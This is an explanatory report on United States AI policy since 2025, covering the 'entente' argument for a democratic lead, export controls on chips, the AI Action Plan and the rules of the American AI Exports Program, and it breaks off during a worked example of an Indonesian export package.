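# "Winning the AI race" as US policy since 2025, and the export of the American AI stack

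## The argument for a democratic lead in AI, and how to test policy against it

Since January 2025 the United States has pursued dominance in artificial intelligence (AI) as a stated national aim. President Donald Trump's executive order of January 23 made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted in *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, a paper from the AI governance research center GovAI. Six months later Trump signed Executive Order 14320, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), which ordered a program to help American companies sell complete AI systems abroad. He introduced a broader AI Action Plan at the same time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs its own program for foreign governments, called OpenAI for Countries.

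An older argument would give such a policy a purpose beyond sales. On this view, democracies should together gain a decisive lead in advanced AI, keep the means of building it from their rivals, share its benefits with partners, and use the lead to shape a safe and free order. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading American AI company, called this the "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The broader argument, which has other supporters and several versions, is called the coalition-lead logic. How closely American practice since 2025 follows it depends on details of chips, licenses and contracts, so those come first.

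### The AI stack, and why governments control chips

Engineers call the layers of technology beneath a service its stack. Executive Order 14320 lists five layers for AI, and a hospital that uses AI to draft patient notes depends on all of them. The bottom layer is hardware: chips designed for AI, the servers that hold them, storage, networking, and the cloud services through which customers rent these machines. Data pipelines and labeling systems collect and tag the examples a model learns from. The model is a program whose behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts. Security measures protect the model and the patients' records from theft and tampering. The application is the part the doctor sees. A full-stack export package offers all five layers to a foreign buyer. The policy analyst Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The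 AI Stack"*, wrote of "a great deal of confusion" about the term's meaning, both inside and outside government.

Governments have the most control over the bottom layer of the stack. Training and running a large model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialized chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make compute useful for governing AI. Large clusters are detectable because they contain thousands of chips and draw a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them from particular buyers. Officials can count chips and measure their performance. A few firms dominate key steps of production, including chip design, fabrication, and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Data, algorithms and trained models are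 much harder to withhold because anyone with a copy can make another.

These firms are not all American. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, credits the lead in chips to companies such as NVIDIA, AMD and Micron in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. Washington therefore needs other governments' help to deny anyone advanced chips or the machines that make them, and for that purpose a coalition is a practical necessity as well as a political ideal.

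Control of chips matters only if chips decide who has the best models. Amodei illustrated the link with made-up numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Researchers keep finding efficiencies, and one that doubles the value of each unit of compute cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. Amodei argued that companies put these savings into larger training runs, because a smarter model is worth so much, and that the best model therefore still goes to whoever has the most compute. Chhabra (2025), who testified for Anthropic before the Senate that December, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese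 developers and would gain from tighter limits on them, which is a reason to look for other evidence but not to dismiss the mechanism. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lays out the same mechanism on independent grounds.

The US government can now restrict access to AI models as well as chips. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) recounts how two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann 2026), in the Washington Examiner, reports that Washington lifted export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after the company added safeguards. A company that serves a model from its own machines can switch it off for everyone, but nobody can recall an open-weight model,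 because its developer has published the parameters for anyone to run.

The main tool for controlling chips is the export license, a government permit to ship a controlled item to a given destination or user. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. When a company applies to ship advanced chips to a country on the restricted list, the government can approve, refuse, or approve with conditions, which it can use to bargain. Microsoft waited a long time for licenses to ship components to its partner G42, the leading technology company of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), while the two governments negotiated terms. It was still waiting after G42 had reportedly divested from Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment, according to *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024).

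A license also covers only the shipment of a chip, so a customer on another continent can still use the chip remotely. In May 2026, Anthropic cited reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers. American law at the time covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, a gap that BIS moved to narrow with a rule in November 2026.

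### The entente strategy

Most of *Machines of Loving Grace* is about what AI could do for health, poverty and work. Amodei was less hopeful about peace and democracy. He thought AI would probably improve propaganda and surveillance, both tools of autocrats, and saw no strong reason to expect it to favor free societies by itself. He concluded that democracies needed the upper hand when powerful AI arrived. He offered the entente strategy as a "current guess" at how to get it, and took the name from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research institute.

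Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies secures its AI supply chain and scales quickly by training larger models on more compute. Meanwhile, it blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. This gives the coalition a clear, though possibly temporary, advantage, which it uses to build military superiority. It also promises a share in the benefits of powerful AI to a growing group of countries if they support its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology on condition of peaceful use. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated. Eventually they too are better off giving up their competition with the democracies, because they receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

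Some of this was already policy in 2024. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary on the essay, notes that the effort to keep semiconductors from authoritarian states had begun. It says the new idea is to offer autocracies the benefits of AI to persuade them to stop competing.

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argues that a temporary lead could be enough because AI systems can eventually help build better AI systems, so whoever is ahead at the right moment may stay ahead. Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, the world would be "bipolar", and China might turn more of its talent and industry toward military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. In a footnote, Amodei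 limits the aim of the controls to denying authoritarian countries military dominance, and says those countries should still enjoy AI's benefits in science and medicine.

The entente passage gives the lead a political use, and Amodei's later essays added a use for safety. In April 2025 he argued that export controls could create a "security buffer". If democracies were one or two years ahead, they could spend part of that time on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, before building the most powerful systems. If the two sides arrived together, neither could slow down without falling behind. Amodei's own doubt in the same essay weakens this argument considerably. He was "quite skeptical" that companies even within democracies would slow down, given the money at stake. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* addressed this by adding a common legal framework to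 restrain the race between companies at home. A lead over China therefore only gives companies the opportunity to be cautious, and someone still has to require them to be.

By June 2026, Amodei had proposed membership rules for the coalition. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another, and spread AI's economic benefits. They would also have to renounce AI-powered repression and keep safeguards against it at home. Ideologically aligned democracies would join first, and less natural partners could follow if they met the standards. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs.

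The entente strategy has had critics from the start. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it is fundamentally flawed and works against American security whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what counts as a lead: on which capabilities, by how much and for how long? A slightly better model would not obviously bring military domination, which also depends on manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. Bauschard also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. The settlement at the end of the entente strategy depends on the answer. Amodei assumes that an isolated rival will come to terms, but it might instead take risks to avoid isolation.

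### Control or the widest possible sale

The entente strategy was one position in a wider debate about how far to share American AI with countries that are neither close allies nor adversaries. Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, conducted dozens of interviews with companies, academics and policymakers, and with foreign officials and analysts in places such as Abu Dhabi, Bangalore and Riyadh. Winter-Levy identified three strategies from these interviews, and admits the groupings are crude.

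A strategy of control keeps the most advanced technology within a small group of countries. The group would include Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, probably allies with key roles in the supply chain such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and perhaps other advanced democracies. India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE would be excluded. Supporters worry that a host government could steal model weights from a data center on its soil or seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. They also fear that each new power at the frontier adds to the pressure to skip safety testing.

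A diffusion strategy aims to sell American AI as widely and quickly as possible. Leaving a cloud service is expensive for customers who have built on it, so the first supplier in a market has a good chance of keeping its customers. Supporters note that American controls on commercial satellites may have helped rival space industries grow. They also point to Saudi Arabia, which faced restrictions on buying advanced American chips and invested $400 million in the Chinese startup Zhipu AI.

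Much of the disagreement is about how quickly AI will take effect. If it brings a sudden jump in national power within a few years, delaying a rival even briefly justifies large sacrifices. If it spreads over decades, as electricity did, the countries that use it most widely gain the advantage, and the main effect of withholding it is that the seller loses customers.

Winter-Levy's third strategy, leverage, is to trade access for concessions. Washington might, for example, supply chips to a country that accepts security monitoring or distances itself from Huawei. The difficulty is asking for enough to justify sharing a strategic technology, but not so much that the deal goes to China. Winter-Levy thought the Biden administration was leaning toward this strategy, a month before it issued its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025.

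Two officials could agree on every fact about a buyer and the chips it wants, yet decide differently on an export license because their aims differ. For example, a monarchy that buys from both American and Chinese suppliers and has committed itself to neither (a "swing state") might want 100,000 advanced chips for a data center that an American cloud company will run. An official whose aim is control would refuse the license because the buyer is not an ally, American model weights would sit on its territory, and the chips could go to a data center in Texas instead. An official whose aim is diffusion would approve the sale quickly, since a refusal invites Huawei into a market that it may then hold for years.

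The coalition-lead logic gives a third answer, which depends on what the monarchy will promise and how big the data center is. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei thought that data centers in less democratic countries posed little risk unless they were very large, and saw some case for building them if companies from democracies controlled them. He advised caution about very large ones. The logic allows no such flexibility toward China. Amodei compared selling China chips in order to spread American technology to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and bragging that Boeing made the casings.

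An export program can therefore fit the argument for a lead by a coalition of democracies or contradict it. In early 2025, GovAI proposed making "strategic promotion" of American AI abroad a third pillar of policy, alongside domestic investment and export controls, with strong security standards attached. Anthropic also supports exporting American AI, and Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, wants the United States to sell advanced compute to the world but not to China. But Amodei rejects treating AI as ordinary trade policy, with the spread of the American stack as the goal.

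### Five elements to look for

No US administration has adopted the entente strategy by name. The first Trump appointees of 2025 almost certainly knew the argument, since Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, had addressed it to them in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected chip controls and judicious regulation. Mazarr and Agachi (2025) observed in a RAND paper, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, that even after the AI Action Plan, a comprehensive national strategy was getting relatively little attention. The coalition-lead logic is therefore an outside standard for judging policy, and a mismatch would not mean that the government had broken a promise.

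The steps of the entente strategy and the later essays reduce to five elements: a capability lead, denial, a coalition, a carrot and the uses of the lead. Supply chains and fast scaling serve the lead, and blocking adversaries is denial. The coalition and the carrot are separate because a government could favor democracies without asking anything of them, or strike demanding bargains with autocracies. Military superiority, time for safety work and the final settlement are uses of the lead.

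| Element | A government that follows it | A government that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Capability lead | Sets out to keep the best models of the United States and its allies well ahead of China's, and tracks the gap | Counts sales or market share as victory, even while the gap in capability shrinks |
| Denial of key inputs | Refuses rivals advanced chips and chipmaking tools, closes workarounds and brings allies along | Licenses advanced chips to rivals for revenue or trade concessions |
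| Coalition of democracies | Gives democracies better access than other states and a say in the rules | Grants access according to money, energy or personal ties |
| Benefits in return for alignment | Exchanges chips, models or finance for commitments on security, rivals' access and repression | Asks buyers only to pay, or to invest in the United States |
| Planned use of the lead | States what the lead is for, such as time for safety work or terms to offer China | Treats being ahead as the goal, with no plan for what follows |

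Some of these observations are stronger evidence about policy than others. The strategy fails without a large capability lead, but American companies might build one without Washington's help, so the size of the lead is weak evidence about policy. There is also no agreed threshold for how large the lead must be. Amodei wrote of a one- or two-year lead in 2025, and Anthropic wrote of 12 to 24 months in 2026. A plan for using the lead is the hardest to observe, because a government might keep its terms for China secret. Published safety rules and their budgets are easier to find.

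Sales to close allies are almost useless for testing which aim a policy serves, because control, diffusion and a coalition lead would all justify shipping chips to Japan. The aims lead to different decisions when a rich autocracy offers to pay full price but makes few commitments, or when China asks to buy.

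## What the official texts say winning means

Orders, plans and speeches are good evidence of the aims officials were willing to state, but not of what they did. Officials can promise to deny chips to adversaries without having to act on that promise until a company applies for an export license. Omissions are also evidence, at least when they recur across documents.

### Dominance, partners and adversaries

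Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on his fourth day in office. It lists human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as the purposes of global AI dominance. It does not define dominance or offer a way to measure it, and it contains nothing about allies, exports or China. It deals with domestic obstacles. Trump told agencies to review everything they had done under President Joe Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. He also wanted American AI free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

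Vice President JD Vance set out a foreign policy for AI at an international summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He made four main points, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). The first was that American AI would remain "the gold standard" and that foreign countries and businesses would see America as "the partner of choice". The others were light regulation, freedom from ideological bias and good jobs for American workers. Vance also promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with American chips. He treated having the best systems and having the most customers as compatible goals.

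Vance told an audience that included Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India, the summit's co-host, that "America wants to partner with all of you." In return, he asked for friendlier regulation. He complained about the European Union's rules on online content and privacy, and warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

Vance came closest to the coalition-lead logic when he discussed authoritarian governments. Some of them, he said, as quoted in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, capture foreign data and spread propaganda. He promised to block such efforts. The American law firm Mintz (2025) also noted his pledge to work with allies to "strengthen and extend" protections against theft and misuse. Vance warned other countries not to rely on authoritarian regimes for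 their technology. In these remarks he treated authoritarian states as thieves or suppliers of technology, and he gave no rule for those that want to buy American AI.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

The White House asked the public that February what the action plan should contain and received more than 10,000 comments. OpenAI and Anthropic replied in March.

OpenAI wanted the government to treat exports partly as a matter of commercial growth and to promote American AI systems around the world. It proposed keeping the three tiers of countries in Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration later withdrew, but changing how countries reached the top tier. They could qualify by committing to "democratic AI principles", which meant using AI in ways that gave their citizens more freedom. China and a few states aligned with it would get no access. At home, OpenAI asked for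 federal rules to override state AI laws, freedom to train models on copyrighted material, faster construction of data centers and power supply, and more government use of AI.

Anthropic based its proposals on a forecast that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. It asked the government to build the capacity to test models for national security risks, raise security standards at AI companies, and secure 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027. It also wanted tighter export controls, including a requirement that countries planning to host very large numbers of American chips first sign an agreement with Washington on preventing smuggling. Like OpenAI, Anthropic favored faster adoption of AI in government, and it wanted better statistics on AI's economic effects.

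The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on July 23, 2025, includes much of what each company wanted but omits several of the companies' more distinctive proposals.

| Request | Company | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Promote American AI abroad | OpenAI | A program to export full-stack packages |
| Best access for countries that commit to democratic AI principles | OpenAI | No such condition |
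| Federal rules that override state AI laws | OpenAI | A milder measure: agencies weigh a state's AI rules when they award federal money |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted material | OpenAI | Nothing |
| Government testing for national security risks | Anthropic | A recommendation to do this |
| Agreements with countries before they host very large numbers of chips | Anthropic | No such requirement, though export deals must meet American security standards |
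| 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 | Anthropic | Support for more power, without that target |
| Better statistics on AI's economic effects | Anthropic | Studies by the Labor and Commerce departments, using data they already collect |

A company's submission can match the plan without having influenced it. Vance had promised to make America the partner of choice a month before OpenAI replied, and GovAI also recommended export promotion early that year. Many other companies wanted more electricity and faster permits. A match on a rare and specific proposal would be better evidence, but the plan includes neither of the two best candidates, OpenAI's democratic top tier and Anthropic's agreements for large chip clusters. Early drafts of the plan or an official's account of how it was written would be much more informative.

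The missing top tier is still informative because a leading American company had proposed a version of the coalition-lead logic to the White House, with better access for countries that used AI to widen their citizens' freedom. The people who wrote the plan may have rejected the idea or never seriously considered it, but their export policy does not include it.

### The alliance in the AI Action Plan

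Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed the plan's introduction. So did David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They described a race for global dominance and predicted that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They did not define an ecosystem or say how to measure its size. They also compared the AI race to the space race and wrote that "the United States and its allies" must win it. The plan does not name an endpoint for the AI race that would be as visible as the Moon landing was for the space race.

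The plan calls for capable models as well as a large ecosystem. Its first pillar, on innovation, begins by saying that America must have "the most powerful AI systems in the world" and also lead in applying them. The plan also calls on the Defense Department and intelligence agencies to regularly compare AI adoption by American, competing and hostile national security agencies, and to collect intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects. It sets no target for the size of the American lead.

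The third pillar of *America's AI Action Plan* covers foreign policy. The summary on the government's website describes the United States as the world leader in data center construction, computing hardware and models. It says the government should turn this advantage into "an enduring global alliance" and keep adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation and investment. The plan treats the alliance as the purpose of the lead. Unlike the entente strategy, in which a coalition uses its lead to bring other states to terms, the plan has no later step in which the alliance offers terms to China.

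Under the export passage, the United States would offer its stack of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The stated reason is that countries that cannot buy American technology will turn to America's rivals, which is also the argument Winter-Levy heard from supporters of diffusion. Government agencies would help selected groups of companies close deals that meet US-approved security requirements.

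Buyers therefore have to meet only two conditions, willingness and security, and neither depends on how a country chooses its government or treats its dissidents. A monarchy that kept Chinese companies away from its chips could qualify where a democracy that insisted on Huawei equipment in its data centers might not. The plan does favor cooperation among "likeminded nations" with shared values, but that passage does not limit sales. It is about the United Nations and other international bodies, where the administration wanted to counter Chinese influence.

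"Willing" could also be read loosely or strictly. Officials might accept a signed purchase order as proof, or they might require the buyer to remove Chinese equipment and open its data centers to inspection. Only decisions about particular buyers can show which reading officials chose.

The plan is much more demanding about denying technology to adversaries. Three of the seven headings in its third pillar concern export controls, and one concerns exports. The plan treats keeping advanced compute from adversaries as a matter of national security, and recommends that officials look into features that report a chip's location, to find smuggled chips. It also recommends new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. Under the plan, allies should adopt similar controls and should not sell adversaries goods that American companies may not. If allies refuse, the plan recommends that Washington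 pressure them with tariffs and with a rule that extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology.

On this point the plan closely follows the coalition-lead logic, since it seeks to deny rivals key inputs and bring allies along. The alliance is more limited than the one Amodei proposed in June 2026. Its members would align their export controls with Washington's, but they would not have to renounce AI-powered repression, and the plan gives them no say in the common rules.

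The plan encourages American companies to publish open-weight models, because these could become global standards in parts of business and research and so have "geostrategic value". The White House left the decision to publish with the developer. Encouraging publication fits the aim of having the world build on American models. It fits less well with the aim of keeping the best capabilities from rivals, because anyone can download an open-weight model, including a Chinese military laboratory.

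### The purpose of Executive Order 14320

January's order had treated dominance as something to protect from bad regulation at home. Six months later, Executive Order 14320 made foreign adoption one of the means to dominance. According to its purpose section, the United States must lead in developing advanced AI and also ensure that its "technologies, standards, and governance models" are used worldwide. This would strengthen relationships with allies and "secure our continued technological dominance".

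The policy section adds a second aim, making the world less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. A sale can serve that aim wherever Chinese suppliers compete, even if the buyer isn't an ally. Neither section defines the allies or adversaries it mentions, or makes democracy a condition. The order's later provisions don't call for spreading free institutions, as the phrase "governance models" might suggest. Their only task of that kind is to help partners create "pro-innovation" rules and conditions that suit American AI systems, which is close to what Vance had asked of the Europeans.

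### Capability or market share

These documents use "winning" to mean both having the most capable models and having the largest share of the world's AI use. The two can reinforce each other, because better models attract customers, whose spending pays for research and more compute. A country that depends on American AI also has more to lose from a break with the United States, and a coalition could use that dependence as leverage.

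The two meanings conflict when a rival wants to buy. Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders 200,000 advanced American chips. An official who measures winning by market share would see a gain, because the sale raises the share of the world's AI that runs on American hardware and takes business from Huawei. But the sale also gives Chinese developers more compute to train models, which narrows the gap in capability, so an official who wants the coalition to keep its lead would see a serious loss.

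In public remarks in 2025, Sacks measured winning by market share. He said the United States would have won if American chips and models were running around the world in five years, and lost if Huawei's chips and Chinese models were running instead. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, extended this reasoning to China itself, arguing for selling Chinese developers enough American chips to get them addicted to the American stack. Amodei was criticizing arguments of this kind when he compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

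Kratsios used both meanings, sometimes within a few sentences of each other. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, called the AI Action Plan "a strategy for winning the AI race". As evidence of America's position, he cited benchmarks on which American services were more capable and cost-effective than their competitors for nearly every application, and the billion people who used the leading American platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. He also cited the market value of American AI and chip companies and nearly $700 billion in planned infrastructure spending that year. He did not estimate by how many months or years American models led China's, which is the figure that matters most for the coalition-lead logic.

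Most of the speech was a sales pitch. Kratsios urged governments to pursue "sovereign AI", meaning AI infrastructure, data or models under their own control, by adopting the best available technology now instead of building everything themselves. American companies would build the data centers, and the buyers would own them: "They build it; it's yours." He also offered technical volunteers from the Peace Corps and finance for developing countries. He did not ask buyers to support democracy, refrain from repression or drop Chinese suppliers. His warning about "tyrannical control" concerned governments that centralize power over AI in the name of safety.

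Brookings, a Washington research institute, saw a willingness in the speech to fit American technology to local needs instead of selling one package to everyone. Chavez (2026) was more skeptical, writing in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* that Washington was offering sovereignty on its own terms while many countries were trying to depend less on the United States. The speech also fits poorly with the texts of July 2025. Kratsios said that America did not want to impose global standards or lock customers in, yet Executive Order 14320 aims at worldwide adoption of American standards. Supporters of diffusion also count on the high cost of switching suppliers. If buyers can switch easily, an early sale secures much less influence than those supporters expect.

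### Later strategy, and a new name for AI

Later documents kept the language of dominance. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal program that uses AI for scientific research. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), describes a race for dominance in AI development, which is the capability meaning of winning. A December order aimed at state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), describes AI leadership as a means to "dominance across many domains".

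The administration's National Security Strategy, released that same December, deals more directly with the choice of partners. It calls for American technology and standards, particularly in AI, to drive the world forward. It also seeks commercial relations with other nations without pressing them toward democratic change that differs widely from their traditions. The AI Action Plan had simply not required partners to be democracies. The strategy gives a general reason for not requiring it, which conflicts with Amodei's idea of trading the benefits of AI for help in promoting democracy.

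By June 2026 security had become more prominent. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), commits the government to work with companies to harden American computer systems, protect intellectual property from theft by adversaries and cultivate advanced AI capabilities. Its policy statement does not include partners abroad. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still gives the aim as a United States that "continues to dominate globally".

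Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, described the foreign side of the policy that month. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that the White House opposed working with international governing bodies on AI frameworks and preferred to shape global norms by staying ahead in technology. American officials were still talking with allies about joint responses to certain national security threats. This position is closer to the coalition-lead logic than Sacks's test is, because it uses technological superiority to shape norms. But the United States would shape them through its own strength and consult allies on particular threats.

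On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" (Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, The White House, 2026). The order's stated reason is that today's systems "far exceed" what people imagined when the older term came into use (quoted in Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). The American AI Exports Program became the American SI Exports Program that autumn.

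Researchers and AI companies usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, but the order's definition does not require that. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley (2026), explains that the new term covers whatever federal law already called AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A bank's fraud detector meets this definition. Executive Order 14179, which promised AI dominance in January 2025, uses the same legal definition. The promise of "SI dominance" therefore covers the same technologies and is not a new commitment to build or control systems smarter than people.

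The renaming could have a larger effect later, because new wording in a statute could change which systems the law covers. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term unless Congress, the president or a federal agency changes them. Federal agencies have mostly complied, although Giella found that the State Department and the Energy Department still mix the two names in their public material. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for frontier language models at or near superintelligence.

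## The American AI Exports Program: its rules and whom it selected

The Commerce Department runs the American AI Exports Program under Executive Order 14320. The program's rules are the closest thing to terms for joining the AI Action Plan's alliance. They are better evidence of policy than speeches, because officials have to apply them to particular companies. The rules cover in detail who may sell, but contain very little about who may buy.

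### From the order to a call for proposals

The order gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to set up the program and told the department to invite proposals from consortia of companies. Under the Federal Register text, a proposal had to cover all five layers of the AI stack and identify the countries or regional blocs it targeted. It also had to explain who would build, own and operate the data centers, list the federal support the companies wanted, and comply with American rules on exports, outbound investment and end users. The secretary chooses among the proposals after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

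The order told agencies to use their existing powers, within the money Congress gives them, and did not create a new fund. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM), the government's export credit agency, can lend to foreign buyers or guarantee their loans. The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) can buy equity, co-finance projects, guarantee credit and insure investors against political risk. The US Trade and Development Agency can pay for feasibility studies and technical assistance. The secretary of state chairs the committee that coordinates these tools, so the department that picks the packages does not control their financing.

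Commerce launched the program on October 21, 2025, 90 days after the order, according to the dates in *Press Releases* from the International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that promotes exports. The next day, EXIM (2025) described the launch as a website and a request for public comment. Commerce asked 28 questions and received 238 comments. It first set a deadline of November 28, then extended it because companies asked for more time.

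In the Federal Register notice, Commerce asked which countries should have priority and why. It also asked whether to create a "trusted partner" status for foreign countries and companies, how they should earn it, and what benefits it should bring. Both choices matter a great deal to the coalition-lead logic, and a trusted-partner status could have been a way to trade access for commitments. The rules Commerce published the following April contain neither a list of priority countries nor a trusted-partner status.

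Another question, about whether a foreign country's leading company could join a consortium, did lead to a policy. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios announced a National Champions Initiative, under which Commerce would include partner countries' leading AI companies in the export packages. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented this as proof that American technology strengthens other countries' own AI industries. The Treasury also announced a World Bank fund to help countries overcome obstacles to adopting AI.

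In March 2026 Commerce described two kinds of consortium. A pre-set consortium is a standing team that offers a full-stack export package without a named buyer. An on-demand consortium forms around one identified foreign deal and supplies only the layers that deal needs. The International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) said that a call for proposals covering both kinds would open on April 1. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout up to that point as delayed and "sometimes marred by confusion". When the call opened, it covered only pre-set consortia, because Commerce had put off the on-demand kind to a later notice.

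### Who may sell

The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Each consortium needs an anchor member, the company that files the proposal and deals with the government. The anchor and its ultimate parent must both be American, so the US subsidiary of a French or Emirati company cannot lead a consortium. The anchor must also have its principal place of business in the United States and experience of selling abroad. A consortium can have any number of members, and a company can join several consortia. In each layer of the stack, the company that supplies the largest share by value must be a member, which makes it harder for a well-known American company to be the public face of a package that other companies mostly supply.

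| Part of the package | Requirement | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | At least 51% US content by value creates a presumption in the package's favor | Commerce can accept less, case by case |
| Models | An owner that is at least 51% American, with no ownership or control from a country of concern | A qualifying American firm can support a foreign open-weight model, or a foreign national champion can supply the model in its home country |
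| Data, security and applications | No member from a country of concern | None |
| Subcontractors and local partners | None from a country of concern | None |

A country of concern is one whose companies US law excludes from a program or transaction. The call for proposals uses the definition in the 2026 defense authorization act. The country currently covered is China, including Hong Kong and Macau, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. The exclusion applies to companies based there and to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese owners. A local telecom company in Africa with a Chinese majority shareholder therefore could not install the system.

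The hardware rule is based on where manufacturing value is added. It counts American parts, assembly and related services, so a server's full value does not count as American merely because an American company sells it. The calculation excludes data, software and models, so a consortium cannot offset foreign hardware by adding expensive American applications. The rule is only a presumption, so Commerce can reject a package that reaches the 51% threshold and approve one that does not.

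The call bars Chinese companies as members, subcontractors and local partners, but it is less strict about Chinese hardware. It requires a consortium to disclose hardware from a Chinese-controlled supplier, whether or not that supplier is a member, and this rule would have little purpose if such hardware were never allowed. A package can therefore probably include some Chinese-made equipment if the consortium declares it and officials agree.

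Companies that supply data, security or applications do not have to be American. A Japanese data-labeling company or a German maker of hospital software could join, so close allies can earn money from the program as well as buy from it. The American ownership or content rules apply to hardware and models, the two layers that matter most for a lead in capability.

The rules for those two layers have an exception for "National Champion Enterprises." In exceptional cases, a foreign company can be the largest supplier of hardware or provide the model, but only in its home country and only if the secretary of commerce finds, after consulting the other departments, that this serves the American national interest. An Indian developer could provide the model as a national champion in a package for India, but not in one for Kenya. The exception benefits a partner country's industry at home without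 helping it compete with American companies in third countries.

The call has no comparable rules for buyers. A consortium may target Norway or Saudi Arabia under the same criteria, and neither country has to hold elections, limit surveillance or remove Chinese equipment from its networks. Export law still applies, and officials consider possible end users in the national security review. Any political commitments from the buyer would have to come from an export license or an agreement between governments.

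### One package under the rules

Suppose an American cloud company assembles a package for Indonesia. The hardware costs $100 million, of which $48 million is US content. The language model comes from a French developer that publishes the model's weights, and an American firm will install the model, adapt it to Indonesian, secure it and maintain it. American and Japanese companies supply the other layers.

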